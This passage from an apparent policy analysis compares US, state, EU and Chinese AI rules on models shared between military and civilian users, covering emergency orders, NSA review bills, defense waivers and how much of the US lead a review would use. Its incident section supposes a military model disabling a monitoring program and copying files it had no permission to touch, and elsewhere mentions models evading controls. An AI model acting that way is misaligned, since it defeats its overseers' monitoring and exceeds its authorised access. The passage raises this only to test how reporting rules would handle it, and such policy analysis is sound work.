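The bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk, as the state laws do, and has no other military exemption. Congress, unlike California, has the power to regulate the Pentagon, so the bill could have covered this activity. The sponsors may have copied the exclusion from California's law, since the wording is almost identical. The word "lawful" could cause trouble, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

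Most of the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't apply to a stronger model that the government trained itself, even without an exemption. The bill covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which may not describe an agency training a model for its own use. Its heavier duties also depend on revenue, which an agency doesn't have in the ordinary sense.

The bill's requirements for companies cover more than public releases. Companies would have to send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the outside assessors would examine internal use too. Selling a model to the Defense Department would count as deployment, because the department is a third party. If that deployment is confidential for security reasons, the company could postpone the public report until it deploys the model without such secrecy, but it would have to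 send the report to Commerce by the time the confidential deployment starts.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. By default, an order would also cover versions made by tuning the same weights, including a military version of a commercial model. The Secretary could exclude the armed forces by limiting an order to particular users or purposes.

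It is less clear whether a suspension order would cover a copy that the military had already installed. The bill lets the Secretary suspend a developer's activities, and a soldier's use of an installed copy isn't obviously part of the developer's "deployment". If it isn't, the military could keep using its current model, but the company couldn't supply a better one while the order was in force. The order would then affect the armed forces very little at first, and much more if it lasted a long time.

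In June the administration relied on export controls. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still act for other reasons, and a court might have to decide whether fear of a foreign hacker is one of them.

#### Where the bill stands

The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, according to Crowell & Moring. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither chamber had passed it by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

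Rep. Trahan is already preparing a new version of the July bill. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that bill names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of state laws it would override. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 she released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models, and that Obernolte had not signed on. The full text was not public at the end of November, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the exclusion for federal activity.

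### The NSA as reviewer

Two other proposals would give a military agency a part in the civilian review. On November 10, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill is with two House committees.

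This is closer to a license than anything in the FRONTIER Act, because release would depend on the government's review. It would apply to the commercial model, on which the race depends, and could delay its release by up to two months. The deadline limits that delay, whereas a reactor's builder had no right to start operating if the AEC was slow.

The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Mark Warner of Virginia that has not become law, would give the NSA access to a model's weights and the software needed to run them 21 days before commercial release. The clause granting access sets no limit on what the agency may do with them. Under such a rule, a civilian release might wait while the military already had the model. The delay would then hinder the armed forces less, but the NSA would have some stake in the capabilities it was supposed to judge.

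### Rules for the military's own copies

Congress has also set rules for commercial models that are "generally available to the public and hosted in classified environments", in Section 6603 of the 2026 defense authorization act (reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The Director of National Intelligence must apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies to these models "to the greatest extent possible". The agencies must also have testing standards that match the level of risk, and secure computers on which to test models before buying them.

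Section 6603 binds only intelligence agencies, not developers or the rest of the government. It covers the models the NSA uses, because the NSA is part of the intelligence community, but not a combat unit's targeting software unless an intelligence agency runs it. The arrangement resembles the self-regulation of the weapons plants, since the agencies that want the models also write the standards. But a commercial model remains subject to some safety rules when an intelligence agency uses it in a classified setting.

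The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced on June 2, would extend such rules to the Defense Department. A senior official would have to give written approval for dangerous uses, including AI that supports lethal targeting, offensive hacking or the launch of nuclear weapons. Before approval, the department would have to test the system, review its legality and plan for failures. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment in each category, or notice within 48 hours afterward in an emergency. The bill was referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee and has not become law.

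Civilian proposals can conflict with these secret networks. California Democrat Ted Lieu plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring. Anthropic had no way to shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks. Congress would have to treat such copies as the military's own systems, exempt them, or give outsiders a shutdown switch, which the Pentagon is unlikely to accept.

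### One model through five stages

The table lists the main duties a hypothetical company would have at each stage of developing and selling a model. In the example, a large American company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and uses it internally. It then sells the model to the public in the United States and Europe, and tunes a version for classified military work. For China, the example is a Chinese company that does the same, with the People's Liberation Army as its military customer. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

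| | Training | Internal use | Public release | Classified deployment | Incident in military service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission | Few duties before release | Documentation, risk assessment, security | None for an exclusively military system | Probably none |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Safety framework, including security for weights | Risk summaries to the state | Public report | Public report with redactions; California yields to a conflicting federal contract | Report some incidents, but not harm from lawful federal activity |
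| China's Interim Measures | Data rules, if the model will serve the public | None | Security assessment and algorithm filing for many services | None | None |
| Section 6603 | None | None | None | Intelligence agencies' policies and tests | No separate reporting duty |
| FRONTIER Act | Registration, framework, outside assessment | Risk summaries, outside assessment | Public report | Report to Commerce, publication postponed | Developer reports within 72 hours of learning of it, with the same exclusion |

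The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply to training regardless of who the eventual customers are. The EU's AI Act requires developers to give notice within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or knowing that they will. But it generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble also exempts some purely internal use. A company that kept a model internal for a year would therefore have fewer duties in the EU than in California.

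All the general laws set rules for the shared model when it is released to the public. The developer keeps all of these duties even if a military version exists. None of the laws in the table lets a company claim that its defense contract exempts the shared weights, as it might have done if lawmakers had followed the 1954 approach literally and exempted anything made under a government contract.

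At the fourth stage, the classified version may need its own report under California's law or the FRONTIER Act if it is new or "substantially modified". Under the federal bill, a significant change in how a company deploys a model can count as a substantial modification, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria. Installing the public weights so that the model refuses fewer requests might therefore require a new risk assessment, even without retraining. Europe excludes the classified system but not the public model it came from.

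The incident is the hardest stage. Suppose the military version switches off a monitoring program and copies files it had no permission to touch, but nobody gets hurt. California requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer can also trigger a report, but this model got around the military's monitoring instead, so the developer would probably not have to report the incident to the state.

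The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement, so this would probably count as loss of control. Lawful federal activity would be a weak defense, because the government didn't order the model to act this way. But the developer's 72 hours to report begin only when it learns enough to suspect an incident, and it may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. The reporting duty might never begin unless the military chose to tell the company, and the bill doesn't require the military to report such incidents itself.

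### Where the shared model could escape

The exclusions for lawful federal activity cover only the military use of an AI system, as does Europe's exclusion when a company also sells the system to civilians. The weights used for both purposes remain regulated because they could harm the public through misuse, theft or loss of control. The nuclear exemption, by contrast, covered the reactors that made the plutonium as well as the finished bombs.

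A company that delays public release avoids more regulation. China's measures would not apply to a model reserved for the army, and Europe's would probably apply very little. This matters if the most dangerous abilities appear first in unreleased models, as Mythos Preview's hacking skill did. If the company later sells the model to the public, it loses this protection, but by then a rival could have stolen the weights or the model could have caused harm inside the company.

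Secrecy could also make the shared model harder to check. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions for national security, though the government would still get the full text of the developer's own reports. Outside assessors are entitled to unredacted records. The section on their access lets companies add security measures to protect trade secrets and business information, but it doesn't mention classified records. Other laws would presumably keep classified records from assessors without clearances, who would then have to judge the shared model without knowing how it behaved in military use.

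Under the same bill's safety standard, a company's precautions are adequate if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, and those benefits don't have to be civilian. An assessor could count the model's value to national defense when deciding whether the commercial version was safe enough. Congress may not have intended this, and the Commerce Department could rule it out when it writes the regulations. If it doesn't, the race could become a reason to accept more risk in the shared model, even without a military exemption.

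The incident stage has a similar problem, because the military and public versions of a model may share a fault. The AI laws have no dependable equivalent of the reporting condition in SpaceX's launch license, which also covered faults on exempt flights. A military user could discover that a model evades its controls, and the public could keep using the same weights without the developer or the civilian regulator learning of the fault.

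## Ways to regulate AI with or without a separate military sector

Most AI laws and bills so far exempt military use of a model but still regulate the weights that military and civilian users share. A government could instead regulate earlier, at training, or later, when people use the finished product. It could also build the separate military sector that AI now lacks. The table shows five designs, though real proposals often mix them.

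| Design | What it regulates | What stays free | Who checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on uses only | Particular uses, such as hiring or hacking | Training, and the model itself | Courts and each industry's regulator | Harm comes before any use, or the user is out of reach |
| Restricted and public versions | What the public gets, and who qualifies for more | Vetted users, including the armed forces | The developer, sometimes with a government agency | Someone steals the weights or gets around the filters |
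| A separate state-run program | Commercial models | The state's own model | The agency that runs the program | The program falls behind the companies, or neglects safety |
| Common training rules with a defense waiver | Every large training run | Runs that the government waives | A civilian regulator | Waivers become routine and cover commercial products |
| Matching limits | The same activity in rival countries | Whatever the agreement omits | Each side, or an international agency | One side cheats without the other noticing |

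### Rules on uses only

In 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued that governments should regulate the use of AI models but not their development. He compared a general model to a computer, whose maker can't prevent every misuse. Regulating use is the easiest approach to combine with an arms race, because a law that stops employers from letting AI reject job applicants unsupervised, for example, doesn't restrict an air force.

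Some existing and proposed rules work this way. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. According to MeriTalk, Representative Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) off government devices. That rule would be fairly easy to enforce because the government is the user.

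The draft Great American AI Act would roughly limit states to regulating the uses of AI. For three years, states could not specifically regulate what a developer does before deployment, though they could still regulate what happens afterward, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would leave development to federal testing and oversight, so the country as a whole would still have rules on both development and use.

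The main weakness of use rules is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. A thief can copy the weights, or the model can evade its controls inside the company. Belfield adds that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after deploying it. Supporters of use rules can reply that theft is already a crime and that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful. That reply works for harms a court can make the company pay for, but it is much less reassuring about an attack whose damage exceeds everything the company owns.

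### Restricted and public versions

Anthropic divided Fable from Mythos on its own initiative, but the government now takes part in such decisions. The June order invites developers to work with officials in choosing the trusted partners who get a powerful model early. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured the company to do so. If the armed forces are among the vetted users, they can use the full model while the public waits or gets a weaker version.

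OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Groups that seldom agree about regulation have criticized it more strongly. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and expects the government to retaliate against companies that skip the tests. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the review is voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as preapproval in practice.

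Much of this criticism is about procedure. The White House finished its review framework by early August and kept it confidential. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or name the participants. Reactor licensing in the 1950s also relied heavily on officials' judgment, but opponents of the Lake Erie reactor could challenge its permit all the way to the Supreme Court.

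Better procedures could answer part of the objection. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests of dangerous skills classified while publishing a threshold, in computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review covers them. Gottheimer defends the government's role by arguing that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. Both arguments seem sound, and they are compatible.

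Neither helps once the weights are public, because anyone can then get the restricted version with a little retraining. The review exempts such open-source models, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report based on unnamed sources.

### A separate state-run program

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Such a program would be the closest AI equivalent of Hanford. If it had the best model, Congress could make licensing for commercial models as strict as it is for reactors without slowing work critical to the race, and the objection's fourth premise would no longer be true.

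But the program would have to keep up with the companies. Belfield thought in 2024 that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did, in a data center drawing 5 gigawatts. He expected this to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Companies raise such sums from investors and customers, whereas the program would depend on Congress to appropriate money every year.

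Belfield proposes a partnership among the United States, its allies and private companies to develop frontier AI. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. He argues that it could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than either a race among technology giants or one nation's megaproject. Civilian and military users would both depend on one public source of models, much as power stations and submarines once depended on the same enrichment plants, so the partnership would not create a separate military sector.

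A rival might also attack a state program. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a theory by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. A huge government data center built to win the race would be an obvious target. Belfield would answer that an allied project with peaceful aims is less threatening, and he includes agreements with adversaries as its last phase, but China might see little difference between American and allied dominance.

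The other danger is that the program may regulate itself too loosely. The Navy has regulated its own reactors strictly, but the agencies in charge of Hanford did not do the same there. Congress waited until 1988 to create an outside safety board for the weapons plants. It could give an AI program such a board from the start, and the board would cause little delay if it could only advise.

### Airliners turned into military aircraft

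AI regulation could take a middle course between a single regime and two separate sectors, as the United States does with some military aircraft. The Air Force's KC-46 tanker is a Boeing 767 with refueling equipment, and the Navy's P-8, which hunts submarines, is a modified Boeing 737. Each is a civilian design with military additions, and different authorities check different parts.

The FAA approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate, and it certified the original 767 in 1982. For the Air Force's tanker, Boeing designed a freighter called the 767-2C, with the extra fuel tanks, wiring and plumbing a tanker needs. The FAA approved this version in December 2017 by amending the 767's certificate. In September 2018 it issued a supplemental certificate covering the refueling and mission equipment. The Air Force then judged for itself that the complete tanker was fit for military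 flying, and accepted the first one in January 2019.

Boeing builds the P-8's airframe at its 737 factory near Seattle and installs most of the military electronics at a separate site. The FAA mainly reviews the airframe and whether the aircraft can safely carry its added equipment, while the Navy decides whether a crew can safely drop torpedoes from it.

The armed forces could have avoided the FAA, because military aircraft don't need civilian airworthiness certificates. They use civilian certification anyway because it gives them a design that others have already tested and a worldwide supply of parts and mechanics. But certification can also delay a program. Boeing had promised 18 tankers by August 2017, and congressional auditors warned that year that FAA approval of key refueling systems was one of the remaining risks to the schedule. The program also had wiring and design problems,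 so certification explains only part of the delay.

If this were copied for AI, a civilian regulator would certify the shared weights and the Defense Department would certify its own tuning, tools and weapons. The department would get an independent check on a product it can't easily inspect itself. The arrangement would work best where the military version uses the same weights as the public version and differs only in its filters and connections.

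The aircraft comparison fits much less well when the department retrains the model. A torpedo rack changes a known part of a 737, and engineers can calculate its effect on the rest. Tuning can alter weights throughout a model, and nobody can yet calculate what else will change. A century of crashes and tests has also taught engineers roughly what makes an airliner safe. Even so, the FAA approved the 737 MAX with a flight-control system that contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The KC-46 had a related system that compared readings from two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one at a time, so the military system was safer in this respect.

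Timing is the difference that matters most for the race. The 767 had been flying for almost three decades when the Air Force ordered the tanker in 2011, and no one expected to beat China with a newer airliner. The military advantage came from the refueling equipment and, for the P-8, the sensors. With a frontier model, the advantage often comes from the newly trained base model, which is the part the civilian regulator would delay.

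### Common training rules with a defense waiver

Belfield's plan for domestic regulation would first require developers to tell the government about planned frontier training runs. Later, they might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power stations prepare similar documents. Eventually, the regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield would add another decision before a model's release, based on independent tests.

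In December 2024, Mitt Romney and other US senators introduced S. 5616, a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office that would oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

A defense waiver could be modeled on the federal hazardous-waste law, which lets the President exempt a government facility for a year at a time. The President might waive approval for a particular AI training run and notify Congress. If the Navy urgently wanted a better model and approval normally took 60 days, a waiver would let the company start training at once and deliver the model up to 60 days sooner.

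A model built under the waiver would also be a commercial product. Congress could limit the waiver to the government's copy, so that the company still had to make its safety case before selling the model to anyone else. But the company could meanwhile use the model for its own research, which its competitors could not do with theirs. Developers would then have a reason to seek defense contracts to get waivers. The weights would also exist before anyone had approved the plans for securing them.

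Opponents of such rules say that any hold on training hurts the leading country most. Belfield replies that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, that each does so once or twice a year, and that they spend a long time planning. They already assess risks while planning, so a regulator could work alongside them and add little delay. This argument is persuasive if the regulator has enough expert staff. But his estimate of how often companies train may be out of date. Anthropic released two pairs of leading models between June and September 2026, though the later pair may have reused much of the earlier training.

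Belfield's proposals also depend on computing power remaining a good guide to danger. He acknowledges that the case for them would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made it a less reliable guide. A regulator watching the biggest data centers could then miss a dangerous training run.

### Matching limits agreed by rivals

If both countries accept the same delay, neither falls behind the other. Brundage and Werner have urged President Trump to make an AI deal with China, and Laiq wants one before domestic regulation. In Belfield's version, an international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without approved rules could not import the most advanced chips. Countries that need foreign chips and can expect to get them would have a strong incentive to adopt such rules. China is a difficult case because the United States already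 restricts its access to these chips and China is developing its own.

Another approach is to restrict weapons rather than AI models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose 2024 work Fujimoto and Benz discuss, propose a ban on using autonomous weapons without human control. Such an agreement would restrict the military sector but not the civilian one, the reverse of the domestic nuclear arrangement.

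Both approaches depend on checking whether the rules are being followed. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Researchers have no comparable measurement of what an AI model will do, and experts disagree on how to interpret the existing methods for looking inside one.

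Regulators could inspect the chips used for AI because they are physical objects. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing, which might make the inspection acceptable to a rival that wants to protect its secrets. The method would help enforce a limit on large training runs, but not a ban on giving a finished model control of a weapon.

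Beijing may also draw its own lesson from the Cold War. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in Beijing in which the columnist reminded a counterpart how long Washington and Moscow had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark doesn't establish Chinese policy, but it shows why Americans who cite nuclear arms control as a success may not persuade their Chinese counterparts.

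The Carnegie Endowment (2026) offers a less demanding alternative to a treaty. It argues that each country can reduce the risks of its own AI whatever the other does, because this protects its own security. Talks would still help both sides learn about each other's safety practices. This approach avoids the problem of verification but brings back the disadvantage of acting alone, which depends on how long the rules take and how big the lead is.

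### How much of the lead a review would use

Most published estimates of the American lead compare the best closed models, nearly all American, with the best open-weight models, now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two groups on hacking tasks alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

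The real gap may be larger. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers can't train on. According to the post, tests could also overstate the gap, since outside companies that host open models may run them badly and lower their scores.

The executive order allows 30 days of government access, and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill could require up to 60. The next table divides those periods by the estimated lead, counting four months as 122 days. The last row doubles Epoch's figure.

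| Estimated lead | Share used by a 30-day review | Share used by a 60-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch's average, and AISI's low estimate) | 25% | 49% |
| 7 months (AISI's high estimate) | 14% | 28% |
| 8 months (Epoch's average, doubled) | 12% | 25% |

These shares help explain the dispute over the length of the review. The May draft order allowed 90 days, about three quarters of a four-month lead, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

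But the table gives the worst case for a review that delays only release. Companies already test new models for weeks before release, and the government's tests could overlap with theirs. Chinese developers also learn from American models once they are public, partly by training on the models' answers, so a later American release may delay Chinese developers too.

It also matters whether the delays add up. If a company keeps training its next model during the review, every model comes out 30 days late, and a four-month lead falls to about three months and stays there. If the company can't start the next model until the review ends, each review adds another 30 days. After four models the delay is 120 days and the lead is almost gone, assuming the rival continues at its old pace.

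According to The Blaze, the secret framework limits how the developer's own employees can use a new model during the 30 days. AI companies increasingly use their latest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so a review that restricts this work partly pauses development, even if it is legally a check before release. Lawmakers who want to preserve the lead could allow internal use under strict security, but internal use is also where a model that evades its controls could first do harm.

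#### The military's place in the queue

Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1 and the armed forces need 60 days to test and install it. Sixty days is optimistic, given how long they took to add ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil.

| Arrangement | Public release | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| No review | March 1 | April 30 |
| 60-day release review, with military testing at the same time | April 30 | April 30 |
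| 60-day release review, followed by military testing | April 30 | June 29 |
| 60-day pause before training ends | April 30 | June 29 |

In the second row, the public waits two months for the model, while the armed forces get it immediately. The government can make civilian review binding without delaying the military version, because the model already exists and copying it costs almost nothing. A pause in training, however, delays the model for everyone, because there is no finished model to hand over early.

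The present review could easily give the military a head start. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that its real purpose is to let the government know what is coming, which could help with offensive hacking as well as defense. The order makes the director of the NSA, a military agency, responsible for deciding which models it covers. But it also subjects the government's access to limits on use and disclosure. Permission to test a model does not extend to using it in operations, so the armed forces would need a separate agreement with the company for that.

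Early access would not help much if the review found a serious fault in the weights. The developer might need weeks of further training to fix it, and until then the armed forces would have to wait or use a model that a civilian regulator had judged too dangerous to release.

### Safety rules that help in a race

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes that every rule is a disadvantage, as the calculation so far has assumed. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains security by dismantling safety oversight, and denies that doing so produces durable technological leads. The short gaps that Epoch and AISI measured give this argument some support, since rivals seem to match each advance within months.

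The case is clearest for rules on protecting the weights. A thief who copies them gets the trained model without paying for the training, and the lead disappears at once. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign state. Companies have probably improved since then, but they have less reason than the government to spend money on security, because the rest of the country would bear much of the loss from a theft.

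A simple calculation shows when such a rule pays for itself. Suppose it delays each model by *d* days and reduces the chance that a rival steals the model by *q*. If a theft would wipe out a lead of *L* days, the rule protects more of the lead than it uses when

q × L > d

With a lead of 122 days, a rule that delays a release by 14 days has to reduce the chance of theft by more than 11 percentage points. A rule that delays it by 30 days has to reduce the chance by about 25 points, which is a large reduction. Many security measures, such as checking employees' backgrounds, needn't delay a release. Others slow research by limiting who can work with the weights, and the formula can include that slowdown only if someone can convert it into days.

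Reliability rules can also help, especially for military users. Hickey thought that unreliability was one of the main reasons better commercial models did not quickly become better weapons. A civilian rule that made models more predictable could therefore lead the armed forces to adopt them sooner. Similarly, the Titan II shook less after NASA insisted on a vibration limit for its astronauts, though the missile had already been good enough to carry a warhead.

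Safeguards can also prevent a more disruptive intervention. If an earlier test had found the weakness that made officials worry about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, users might have faced a planned delay instead of suddenly losing access. This is speculative, since officials might have reacted the same way to any model with those abilities.

The opposing view is that the leader can't give up even a small part of its advantage. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (Binary Breakaway, 2026) reports that after canceling the first signing of the order in May, Trump said he wanted to avoid anything that would "get in the way" of the American lead. The Blaze argues that a review gives China more time to steal American technology and catch up, and that only faster development can counter Chinese AI. A longer wait does leave the weights exposed for longer,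 but that is at least as much a reason to guard them during the review as to skip it.

The view is strongest for offensive hacking. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One of their tests used 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. If a slightly better model can break into a system that the next best can't, an intelligence agency that gets the better model a month late could miss an opportunity that doesn't return. The agency could avoid this by getting the model before the public does.

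Early access doesn't address another version of the argument. If the newest models speed up the development of their successors, a one-month delay now could reduce a country's lead by more than a month later on, because the lead would otherwise have grown. AISI's recent figures suggest that the gap is narrowing instead, at least for models whose developers release them, but they don't cover what American or Chinese companies have kept to themselves. A government worried about this kind of growth would have good reason not to pause training unilaterally, but much less reason to object to a release review that lets the developer continue its research, or to a rule requiring the developer to secure the weights.
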